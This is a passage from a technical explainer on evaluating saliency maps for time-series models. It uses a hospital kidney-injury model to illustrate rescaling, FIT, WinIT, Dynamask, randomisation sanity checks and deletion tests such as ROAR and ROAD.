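The map highlights the right hour, but its values for the two variables are in the ratio 6 to 5 at every hour, even for a patient whose potassium was normal throughout. The gradients are accurate, since a higher potassium would raise the logit, but they don't show which reading was unusual. Real networks compute many such sums, so the ratio can vary. In an image network, each early filter covers only a small patch of the table, so variables that are far apart in the table are combined only in later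 layers.

Ismail and colleagues warn against using this result to justify treating time series as images, because doing so often reduces accuracy. The planted rectangles also suit an image network, but the columns in a hospital table are in arbitrary order, so neighbouring variables may be unrelated.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since most maps found the right time steps, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring time and variables separately. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any existing saliency method:

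1. Compute the ordinary map.
2. Set all variables at one time step to zero, recompute the map and add up the absolute changes over all cells. The total is that step's time relevance. Repeat for every step.
3. In each step whose time relevance exceeds a threshold, set one variable at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map again. This gives each variable's feature relevance.
4. Multiply the two numbers to get the cell's score.

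Suppose masking hour 31 changes the kidney model's map by 2.0, masking only creatinine changes it by 1.5, and masking only potassium changes it by 0.1. Creatinine then scores 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0 and potassium scores 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.2, a much clearer difference than 1.2 versus 1.0.

The rescaling procedure can fail badly because it measures changes in the map rather than in the output. The memory-cell network without a cap has the same gradient for every input, so masking never changes its gradient map and every rescaled score is zero. Rescaling a gradient-times-input map avoids this problem. Rescaling an integrated-gradients map also makes it lose completeness.

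Rescaling adds a lot of computation. For the 48 × 51 kidney table, rescaling every hour takes 48 + 48 × 51 = 2,496 additional maps. If only five hours pass the threshold, the total falls to 48 + 5 × 51 = 303, but integrated gradients at 200 steps per map would still require 60,600 gradients. A faster variant masks each hour once and each variable once across the whole stay, which takes 99 maps. But if creatinine mattered at hour 10 and urea at hour 40, this variant would also highlight creatinine at hour 40 and urea at hour 10, because it multiplies one score per hour by one score per variable.

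For the temporal convolutional network, rescaling the plain gradient raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the two measures over many cut-offs, from 0.331 to 0.399 on Middle Box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on Moving Box. These are relative gains of 21 and 49 per cent over a weak starting point. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several baselines, already scored 0.344 and 0.288 without rescaling, so the gain over the best unrescaled method is only about 0.05 on each. In the standard versions of both designs, more than 35 per cent of cells carry signal, so even a random ranking would have fair precision, but the published comparison does not include the random control. Even after rescaling, much of the saliency still falls on noise.

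### Training a network for cleaner maps

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, change how the network learns. During training, they find the cells with the lowest gradients, replace them with random values, and penalise the network if its prediction changes. The loss for one example is

classification loss + λ × KL(prediction for the original ‖ prediction for the masked copy)

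The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The penalty pushes the network to ignore cells with low gradients. Training an image classifier this way took about 155 minutes instead of 47.

The results on the benchmark's ten designs depended on the network. With integrated gradients, the temporal convolutional network's precision score rose from 0.233 to 0.291 above the random control. The ordinary LSTM stayed below random precision with all six saliency methods, and the transformer's precision fell with five of the six. Circularity is also a risk for recurrent networks. If an early hour has a low gradient only because the gradient faded, the penalty could train the network to ignore an hour it should use.

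### Replacing a reading with a plausible one

Another approach leaves the network and its gradients alone, and measures what each reading adds to the prediction. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced Feature Importance in Time (FIT) for models that make a prediction at every step. The score for a reading at time t is

KL(prediction at t ‖ prediction at t − 1) − KL(prediction at t ‖ prediction at t with only this new reading)

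The first term measures how far the prediction moved when the new row of data arrived. The second measures how much of that move remains unexplained if the model receives only the reading being scored from that row. FIT fills in the row's other readings with a generator, a second network trained to produce plausible values from the patient's history, and averages the predictions over several draws.

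Suppose the predicted risk jumps from 20 to 60 per cent at hour 31. The first term is 0.38. With only the new creatinine value, the model predicts 50 per cent, so the second term is 0.02 and creatinine scores 0.36. With only the new potassium value, the prediction stays at 20 per cent, so potassium scores 0. A reading that on its own lowered the predicted risk to 10 per cent would score −0.37.

FIT fails when the model responds late to a reading. Suppose a spike occurs at hour 31 but the prediction doesn't change until hour 33. At hour 31 the first term of the FIT score is zero, so no reading can score above zero. At hour 33 the prediction jumps, but the new readings don't explain the jump.

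*Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) introduces WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) to handle delays between a reading and its effect on the prediction. To measure how much creatinine at hour 31 contributed to the prediction at hour 33, WinIT compares the effects of two replacements. Suppose the prediction is 70 per cent. Replacing creatinine from hour 31 onwards with generated values lowers it to 30 per cent, a change of 40 points. Replacing it only from hour 32 onwards lowers the prediction to 68 per cent, a change of 2 points. WinIT credits the reading at hour 31 with the difference, 38 points. The reading at hour 30 gets no credit, because replacing creatinine from hour 30 onwards also changes the prediction by 40 points. WinIT then averages these credits over a window of later predictions.

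Leung and colleagues compared the methods on three simulated tasks. In Spike, the label changes as soon as the first of three variables spikes, and in Delayed Spike it changes two steps later. In State, the system switches between two hidden states, which determine which variable drives the label. The correct answer is the driving variable at the moment of the switch. Augmented occlusion, a simpler method, replaces a reading with a random value of the same variable from the data. The numbers are areas under the precision-recall curve.

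| Method | Spike | Delayed Spike | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.022 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |

WinIT performs best overall, but its own inventors ran the test. DeepLIFT comes close to it on both spike tasks and needs no generator. Augmented occlusion beats FIT on the plain Spike task, as it did in Tonekaboni and colleagues' original experiments (0.932 against 0.866).

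The same team also applied the methods to a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, whose area under the curve was 0.81. Hiding the 50 readings per patient that each method ranked highest lowered the area by 0.099 for WinIT, 0.082 for Dynamask, 0.073 for FIT and 0.020 for integrated gradients. Hiding a reading also hid all later readings of the same variable, which favours methods that flag early hours. Under two stricter rules, WinIT still came first, but the order of the gradient methods and the other removal methods changed.

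### Learning a mask

Dynamask, from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, scores all cells together. It gives each cell a mask value m between 0 and 1 and blends the reading x with the average μ of its neighbours in time:

m × x + (1 − m) × μ

If creatinine is 1.2, 2.0 and 1.2 in successive hours, the average is 1.47. A mask value of 1 keeps the peak at 2.0, and a value of 0 flattens it to 1.47. An optimiser adjusts the mask values so that the model's prediction changes as little as possible. One penalty limits the mask to a chosen share of cells, and another discourages jumps in the mask values from one hour to the next. With a share of 5 per cent, about 122 of the kidney table's 2,448 cells would keep their values. The analyst can also search for the smallest share that still reproduces the prediction.

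Dynamask with a moving average can find a sudden change but not a level that is steadily too high. If a patient's creatinine has been 1.4 since admission, the average of the neighbouring time steps is also 1.4, so masking those values doesn't change them and they never need to be kept.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on a version of the State data in which the driving variable counts as correct at every step, so exactly a third of the cells are salient. Dynamask marked 32 per cent of cells as salient, and integrated gradients marked 87 per cent. The gap depends partly on the cut-off for marking a cell, a normalised score of 0.5. The two methods were close when judged only on how they ranked the cells, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.85 for Dynamask and 0.79 for integrated gradients.

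In Tonekaboni and colleagues' experiment, where only the moment of the switch counted, integrated gradients had scored 0.041. Some of the difference arises because a random ranking scores far higher when a third of all cells are correct. But the two versions also test different things. Integrated gradients does well at identifying which variable is driving the prediction now, but badly at identifying what has just changed.

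Dynamask's scores are also hard to compare because most of its mask values are close to 0 or 1. This produces many ties, and the score depends on how the analyst draws the precision-recall curve between tied points. Leung and colleagues found that its score on State fell from 0.278 to 0.038 without interpolation, while the other methods' scores barely changed.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

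Methods that mask the input now dominate research on explaining time-series models, and learned masks have been the more successful kind, according to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026). Integrated gradients, Dynamask and WinIT remain standard baselines, for example in *CoLaX* (November 2026). FIT is becoming less common, and *TimeSAE* (2026) omits it on the grounds that WinIT performs better.

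Many of the recent wins come from papers that introduce a competing method. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that their method, TimeX++, consistently beats the alternatives on simulated and real data. They criticize Dynamask because a masked series may look like nothing in the training data, which makes the model's response to it unreliable. TimeX++ therefore trains a generator to turn the masked series back into a realistic one.

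Dynamask adjusts its mask against the model's own output, so it has a built-in advantage on any test that measures changes in that output. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) calls such methods "near-oracles on fidelity metrics by construction". Yadav and Subbian's case for learned masks in intensive care has a similar problem. They found that gradient maps concentrated on the current time step and were almost empty for earlier hours, and they favour masks partly because masks can enforce smoothness over time. But a method that penalises jumps will tend to produce smooth maps whatever the network does. The maps also came from two patients, with no planted signal to check them against.

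Stronger support comes from *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*. It considers FIT, WinIT and Dynamask the closest of the existing methods to meeting its conditions for a faithful explanation, because they replace values with ones that fit the surrounding series. (Variables that predict each other over time cause trouble for many other methods.)

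*Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) compared the parts of heart traces highlighted by 13 methods with the regions that cardiologists should examine under clinical guidelines. Gradient methods overemphasised the tall waves, and the plain gradient's coverage of the guideline regions varied widely between heart conditions. The comparison mainly tests plausibility, since an accurate network may use parts of the trace outside those regions.

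Hospital records are also hard to use with the standard versions of FIT and WinIT, which assume dense, regular measurements. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) points out this assumption and had to adapt both methods to records that list events. In the kidney table, where zeros fill most of the gaps between blood tests, an unadapted generator would learn to reproduce those zeros.

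Because the network type matters so much, a hospital team has good reason to run its own planted-signal test before choosing a method. Baer (2026) offers a software package for this, *xaitimesynth*, because each study had been building its own test data from scratch. The team could train a network of the same type as the kidney model on simulated series and check which method finds both the hour and the variable of the planted signal. A method that fails this test is a poor choice for the real model, but one that passes could still fail on real records, which have gaps and correlated blood tests.

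## Testing whether a saliency map depends on the model

A planted-signal test uses simulated data and usually a substitute network. Other checks need no correct map for comparison, so they work on the deployed model and real records. The analyst changes the model or the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the map. If the analyst replaces the trained weights with random numbers, the map should change. If the same reading is given in different units, the map should stay the same. The map should probably also stay about the same after a change too small to affect the prediction, although a faithful map can fail this third check.

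### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two randomisation tests. Applied to the kidney model, the first would go as follows:

1. Compute a patient's map with the trained weights.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and recompute the map.
3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
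4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

One of their similarity measures was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the cells in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Another was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures.

The second test shuffles the training labels, so that each patient's record is paired with another patient's outcome, and trains a new network on them. This network can memorise the shuffled outcomes (the team trained theirs to over 95 per cent accuracy on the training data), but its predictions on new cases are no better than chance. If its maps resemble those of the properly trained network, the maps don't show what the properly trained network learned.

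The team ran both tests on image classifiers. The plain gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the activations and gradients of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It sets negative gradient values to zero on the way back through each rectifier, which produces cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp boundaries in a picture without using a trained network.

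Time series also have edges, such as a sudden rise in creatinine. Suppose a filter in an untrained convolutional network happens to compute, from the second hour on, the current creatinine reading minus 1.2 times the previous one. The network then applies a rectifier and adds up the results. For the readings 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, the filter's output is positive only at the jump, where it is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The gradient is therefore 1 at the hour of the jump, −1.2 at the hour before and 0 everywhere else. A doctor would see a map that highlights the rise in creatinine, even though the network is untrained.

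Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the team had scrambled several blocks of layers. The rank correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. Both methods multiply by the input, which does not depend on the weights. For the input (4, 0, 1), the memory-cell network's gradient-times-input map was (1, 0, 1). If random weights gave a gradient of (−0.6, 0.3, 0.8), the map would be (−2.4, 0, 0.8). The second step's score is zero in both maps because its input is zero.

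### Signs and zeros

An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), criticized integrated gradients more strongly. In a note about that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed its result to two choices in the analysis.

One was taking absolute values, which treats scores of +2 and −2 as the same. The other was including pixels that always score zero. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black, and with a black baseline integrated gradients gives each of them exactly zero for any network. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation. For example, two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of the entries in each are set to zero in the same places.

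When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero as they scrambled the network. When they took absolute values but left out the black pixels, it levelled off at around 0.4. They got the same figure, 0.424, by multiplying the digits by random numbers, so the input alone accounts for the remaining correlation. They concluded only that the experiment had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports results both with and without signs.

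A kidney table whose empty cells are filled with zeros has the same problem. If 80 per cent of the cells are empty and the baseline is zero, the absolute values of two unrelated maps will have a rank correlation of about 0.98. An analyst who runs this test on patient records should keep the signs and compare only the cells that differ from the baseline.

Text models seem less prone to this error. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) scrambled an image classifier and a version of BERT, a transformer, trained to judge whether film reviews are positive. For images, leaving out the multiplication by the input nearly halved the SSIM between the original and scrambled maps. For text, the median similarity fell to around zero with or without the multiplication. A token's score adds up terms for the hundreds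 of numbers that represent the token, and the team suggests that positive and negative terms cancel, which removes most traces of the input. The study tested only one text model, and its results varied more between runs than those for images.

### Similar maps from different networks

A trained network and a random one may also have similar maps because both maps are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. Both networks therefore respond mostly to the digit, and a correct map of either one highlights it. Their similarity then reveals little about the saliency method.

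To separate these possibilities, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. On these tasks, guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, did as well as the plain gradient. The evidence is a set of example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the 2018 test but doubt that it is demanding enough to help anyone choose between methods.

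Recurrent networks could cause the same confusion. An LSTM with small random weights has forget gates close to 0.5, so its map highlights only the last few hours. A trained LSTM that forgets quickly will have a similar map. An analyst comparing the two might blame the saliency method for a resemblance that comes from the network's design.

A more basic problem is that noisy maps score well on the test, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. SSIM is lowest when two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that ignored the network and filled the map with random numbers would get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep rectifier networks vary so erratically that they resemble noise, which could explain much of the plain gradient's success.

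They also showed that scrambling from the top down preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to a variable, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map scores that variable at zero before and after scrambling. Large activations in the lower layers also tend to stay dominant whatever random weights come next. By their formula, if every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of equal size, the smaller group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the larger one. Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged and are used throughout transformers, preserve even more. When they scrambled a late layer in one network with skip connections, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

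When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the fall in the network's score, the order of the methods reversed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They acknowledge that this kind of test also has faults, because a partly blurred picture is unlike the training data. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test. If a map does not change at all, the method may be faulty, but a larger change does not indicate a better method.

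### Repairing the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two replacements for the original test. The smooth version averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing, so that a method gains less from noise. It also scrambles the network from the bottom up. Gradient methods did worse under this version than under the original. The gap between the most and least similar maps narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

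The efficient version needs just two maps, one from the trained network and one from a fully random network. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and computes the entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores spread across the bins. The result is

(entropy of the random network's map − entropy of the trained network's map) / entropy of the trained network's map

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. A method that always produces noise gets about zero, because its entropy is equally high before and after scrambling. This corrects the bias that Binder and colleagues found, but the entropy does not depend on which cells have the high scores. If scrambling moved every highlight to a different hour but kept the overall spread of scores the same, the result would be zero even though the map had changed.

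The ranking of methods depended heavily on the version of the test. In the efficient test, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on every task, and a deliberately random map sometimes outranked LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad by a small margin. All the methods' maps changed at least somewhat, so every method passes if the test is scored as yes or no.

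Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests for reliability. A reliable test's results should stay the same after a minor disturbance and change after a severe one. At least one of their two versions beat the original in all 16 settings, but usually only slightly. The best scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

In recent studies, the outcome of the test still depends on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) introduces an image transformer that produces its own map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the overlap between their top tenths was 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance, which looks like a pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of an image network and tested a variant of LRP. The rank correlation between the original and new maps was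 about 1.00, but their SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56.

Randomisation tests of time-series and language models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Work on time series tends to check maps in other ways. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), for example, uses planted signals and measures how the prediction responds when the highlighted points change. A hospital team therefore has little published guidance on what a normal result looks like for its type of network. It can still run the test, which takes little compute, with several sets of random weights and more than one similarity measure. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both of the original tests and still be uninformative for the task.

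### Shifting the input

The second check changes how the data are recorded without changing the model's behaviour. Take a model with one input, f = 2x + b, at x = 1. Suppose a software update adds 3 to every x, and an engineer lowers b by 6 to compensate. The output stays the same for every patient, but some of the explanations change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 2 + b | 8 + (b − 6) = 2 + b |
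| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moved by 3 | 2 | 2 |

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* applies this test to a network that reads handwritten digits. One version of the network took pixels from 0 to 1 and the other took pixels from −1 to 0, with its first layer adjusted so that both always gave the same answer. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps were identical for the two versions, even though guided backpropagation fails the original randomisation test. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline changed. Integrated gradients with a black baseline did not, because black was set to the lowest pixel value, which shifted with the data.

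The researchers then designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat. The network's predictions stayed the same, but the saliency maps for a digit showed the cat. Integrated gradients failed with either baseline this time, because a plain black image does not follow a patterned shift. Anyone looking at the picture would notice the cat, but the researchers doubted that anyone would notice an equivalent distortion in a language or audio model. It would be no easier to spot in a table of blood results.

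They blamed the methods, and proposed that any reliable method should give the same map before and after such a shift. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) argues that the comparison was unfair, because the black baseline moved with the data and the zero baseline did not. Moving the zero baseline by the same amount restored the original map. This also works for the cat, because when the input and the baseline shift together, the distance between them and the gradients along the path stay the same.

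Rules that theorists have proposed for attribution methods support this objection. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains that one of them, affine scale invariance, requires a feature's score not to depend on the feature's units or zero point. In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's formal statement, converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius means converting the baseline too. Suppose the kidney model's logit rises by 0.5 per degree Celsius and a patient's temperature is 39 °C, or 102.2 °F. Gradient times input gives 19.5 in Celsius and 28.4 in Fahrenheit. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 37 °C, or 98.6 °F, gives 1.0 in both.

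The problem with integrated gradients, then, is that the analyst never stated the baseline in real units. Calling it "zero" is not enough, because zero means the average patient if the software standardises the data and the lowest recorded value if it rescales them to run from 0 to 1. It is fairer to blame the method itself for gradient times input, because its baseline is fixed at zero. Standardising the data before they reach the model removes any constant shift, but the 2017 study warns that this would not protect against every possible transformation.

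### Tiny changes to a reading

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if a change to the input too small for a person to see can substantially alter the explanation without altering the predicted label. They searched for such changes to photographs and found them for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The altered maps often highlighted areas that no viewer would consider relevant. Because they looked for the most damaging changes, their results describe a worst case and can't be used to estimate how often ordinary measurement noise would have the same effect. They also warn that someone could use the technique to draw a doctor's attention away from the part of a scan that matters.

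This happens because a network of rectifiers is made up of flat pieces joined at creases, and the gradient jumps wherever the input crosses a crease. Suppose an alarm equals the larger of two standardised readings. If the readings are 1.00 and 0.99, the gradient is (1, 0). If the second reading rises to 1.01, the gradient becomes (0, 1), although the alarm has only gone from 1.00 to 1.01. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline flips in the same way, from (1, 0) to (0, 1.01). Both maps describe the alarm correctly, but a doctor who saw only one would not realise how close the other reading had come to setting off the alarm.

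*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) traces the problem to curvature, meaning how fast the gradient itself changes, and proposes rounding off the creases. The analyst replaces each rectifier with a smooth function called softplus:

softplus(x) = log(1 + e^(βx)) / β

A smaller β gives a rounder curve. In the alarm example, the larger reading equals the second reading plus the rectified difference between the two. With softplus in place of the rectifier and β = 10, the map for (1.00, 0.99) is about (0.52, 0.48), and the map for (1.00, 1.01) is about (0.48, 0.52). The two maps are nearly the same and show that both readings matter.

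For a network with one layer, this rounding produces approximately the map that SmoothGrad would produce from an unlimited number of noisy copies, and it takes far less computation. However, the map then describes a slightly different model. The rounded alarm gives 1.06 for the first pair of readings instead of 1.00, and a smaller β would increase the difference. A developer can avoid this mismatch by training and deploying a smooth network from the start. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) does this with a modified softplus, whose β the network learns, and a penalty for sharp curves. A hospital that has already bought a model cannot do this, so it would have to smooth the map or report how much the map varies.

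### Can people use the maps to find a hidden shortcut?

A map may pass all three checks and still not help its reader. Many teams want saliency maps to reveal when a network relies on something irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this task in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added an artificial cue to one class of training images. In hand X-rays, from which the network had to judge bone age, the cue could be a hospital tag on the youngest patients' images. Other cues were a stripe pattern and a slight background blur.

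To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, then counted how many predictions switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a network spurious if more than 85 per cent switched and normal if fewer than 10 per cent did. They could then compare the explanations for the two kinds of network.

When the tester knew which cue to look for, saliency maps and TCAV could both detect the tag and the stripes, but they were less effective for the blur. Someone unaware of the cue would be working with images that don't contain it, and on such images the explanations could not reliably distinguish a network that relied on the cue from a normal one. The saliency maps also highlighted cues that a normal network did not use.

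The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw TCAV results, some saw the training images that most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers also divided participants into two groups, warning one about possible cues and giving the other no warning.

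Participants who received no warning did not detect the problem, whichever explanation they used. Among those who were warned, only TCAV helped, and only when the cue was visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes the milder view that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues, and offers a score for comparing kinds of explanation on this task. The 2022 experiments also used only images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar study of text classifiers in which a method's success depended on the task and the cue.

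The kidney model's most likely shortcuts, such as the hour of a blood test or whether one was ordered, are at least as hard to see as a blurred background. A hospital team should therefore list the shortcuts it suspects before opening any maps, then compute maps for patients whose records contain them. Because of the false alarms, it should also test each suspected shortcut directly, as the researchers did with their cues. For example, to test whether the model relies on the timing of blood tests, the team can take patients the model rates as low risk, move their daytime tests to 3 a.m. without changing the results, and count how many the model now rates as high risk.

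## Scoring saliency maps by deleting inputs

Changing a record and watching the prediction can also test the saliency map. If the map is right about which cells the kidney model relies on, deleting those cells should change the prediction more than deleting others. Researchers first used this deletion test on images, and it has become the usual way to score maps when nobody knows the correct one.

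### Rank, remove, re-run, plot

For one patient, the test has four steps:

1. Rank all 2,448 cells by their scores in the map.
2. Replace the top 50 with a fill value, such as the training average.
3. Run the model on the altered record and note the probability of the class it originally predicted.
4. Repeat with the top 100, the top 150 and so on, and plot the probability against the number of deletions.

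A steep fall suggests that the map found cells the model uses. But the probability may fall whichever cells the analyst deletes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, therefore use a degradation score, which compares two curves:

degradation score = (1/m) × Σᵢ (probability after step i, lowest-ranked first − probability after step i, highest-ranked first)

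Here m is the number of steps. Suppose the kidney model gives a patient a 60 per cent risk of injury.

| Deletions | Highest-ranked first | Lowest-ranked first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 150 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The degradation score is the mean difference, about 0.25 out of a maximum of 1. A score of zero means the map's order makes no difference, and a negative score means the lowest-ranked cells matter more than the highest-ranked ones.

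Baer and colleagues applied the score to five saliency methods, two convolutional networks and four public collections of sensor readings. Integrated gradients and feature occlusion usually scored near the top, while the plain gradient often scored around zero or below. Feature occlusion, which replaces readings and measures the change in output, has the same built-in advantage as Dynamask on such tests.

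The choice of fill value can change whether the test rates a map as good or bad. For one network trained on sensor data from semiconductor production, the same feature occlusion maps scored 0.278 with zeros as the fill value and −0.204 with random noise.

A random ranking is another useful control. *NVExplain* (2026), a method for explaining forecasts, includes one in its deletion test. On exchange-rate data, integrated gradients passed the test 83.8 per cent of the time, a random ranking 17.3 per cent, and a ranking by the network's attention weights 13.3 per cent, so the attention ranking did no better than chance.

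### Records unlike any in training

Overwriting 500 cells of a kidney record with averages creates an off-distribution input, one unlike the records the model was trained on. The model's prediction may change because the record is unusual, even if the overwritten cells were unimportant.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. An image classifier correctly labelled 76.7 per cent of ordinary photographs. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

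Hooker and colleagues proposed a method called remove and retrain (ROAR). The analyst computes a map for every example in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-ranked share of each example's inputs, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training set, and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. They used five levels of removal and trained five networks at each, so scoring one saliency method took 25 training runs per dataset.

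One test of the procedure used simulated data with 16 variables, only four of which carried information about the label. It used the worst possible ranking, which put the useless variables first. When the model was not retrained, accuracy still fell quickly as variables were deleted, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75 per cent of the variables were gone and deletion reached the useful ones.

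On three photo datasets, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy maps and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

Retraining takes computing time, and it also measures the accuracy of a new network, which may use different inputs from the original. If the kidney model relies on creatinine and the map correctly highlights it, the retrained network can use urea instead and stay accurate, so the map will seem to have failed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They remove inputs at several levels, partly because a sudden drop in accuracy can show when the last substitute has been removed.

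ROAR can also give an unfaithful map a better score than a faithful one. Suppose a badly trained kidney model relies on a variable that has nothing to do with kidney injury. A faithful map highlights that variable, but deleting it doesn't make the retrained network less accurate. A fixed map that highlights creatinine for every model would score better. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) use a similar two-variable example to prove that a map containing no information about the model can beat one that identifies exactly what the model uses. To that extent, ROAR scores a map more on whether it finds the inputs that predict the outcome than on whether it finds the inputs the model uses.

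The shape of the deleted area also affects the score. Song and colleagues deleted half of each picture in a set of bird photographs at random, without using any information about the model. When they deleted scattered pixels, retrained networks still reached 71 per cent accuracy, but when they deleted a single rectangle, accuracy fell to 28 per cent. Blurring a saliency map, which makes its highlights clump together, improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The effect of shape may explain part of the 2018 result, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful variants tended to remove whole objects.

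The choice of which inputs to delete can even reveal the correct class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that detects whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so the deleted area is on the left for one class and on the right for the other. A retrained network can use the position of the deleted area to classify the picture, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. The same could happen with the kidney model if maps for injury patients highlighted creatinine and maps for everyone else highlighted blood pressure.

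Rong and colleagues' alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), replaces deleted pixels with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels, so that a network can't easily detect the deletions. They found that retraining the network made little difference to the results with this method, and skipping it reduced computation by up to 99 per cent. ROAD still favours maps with clumped highlights. Blurring the maps improved their ROAD scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

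These experiments used images, and there is less evidence from time series. A retrained network could probably reconstruct a missing hour of blood pressure from the hours on either side but not a missing day, so maps with clumped highlights may have an advantage in time series too. *TimeSliver* (2026) applies a retraining test to time series and averages the results over four network designs, because the outcome depends on how the analyst fills the gaps. A team that cannot retrain can at least measure how unusual its altered records are. Zheng and colleagues estimate how densely the training data cover each region of possible inputs and check whether altered series fall in sparse regions.

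### Effects that cancel

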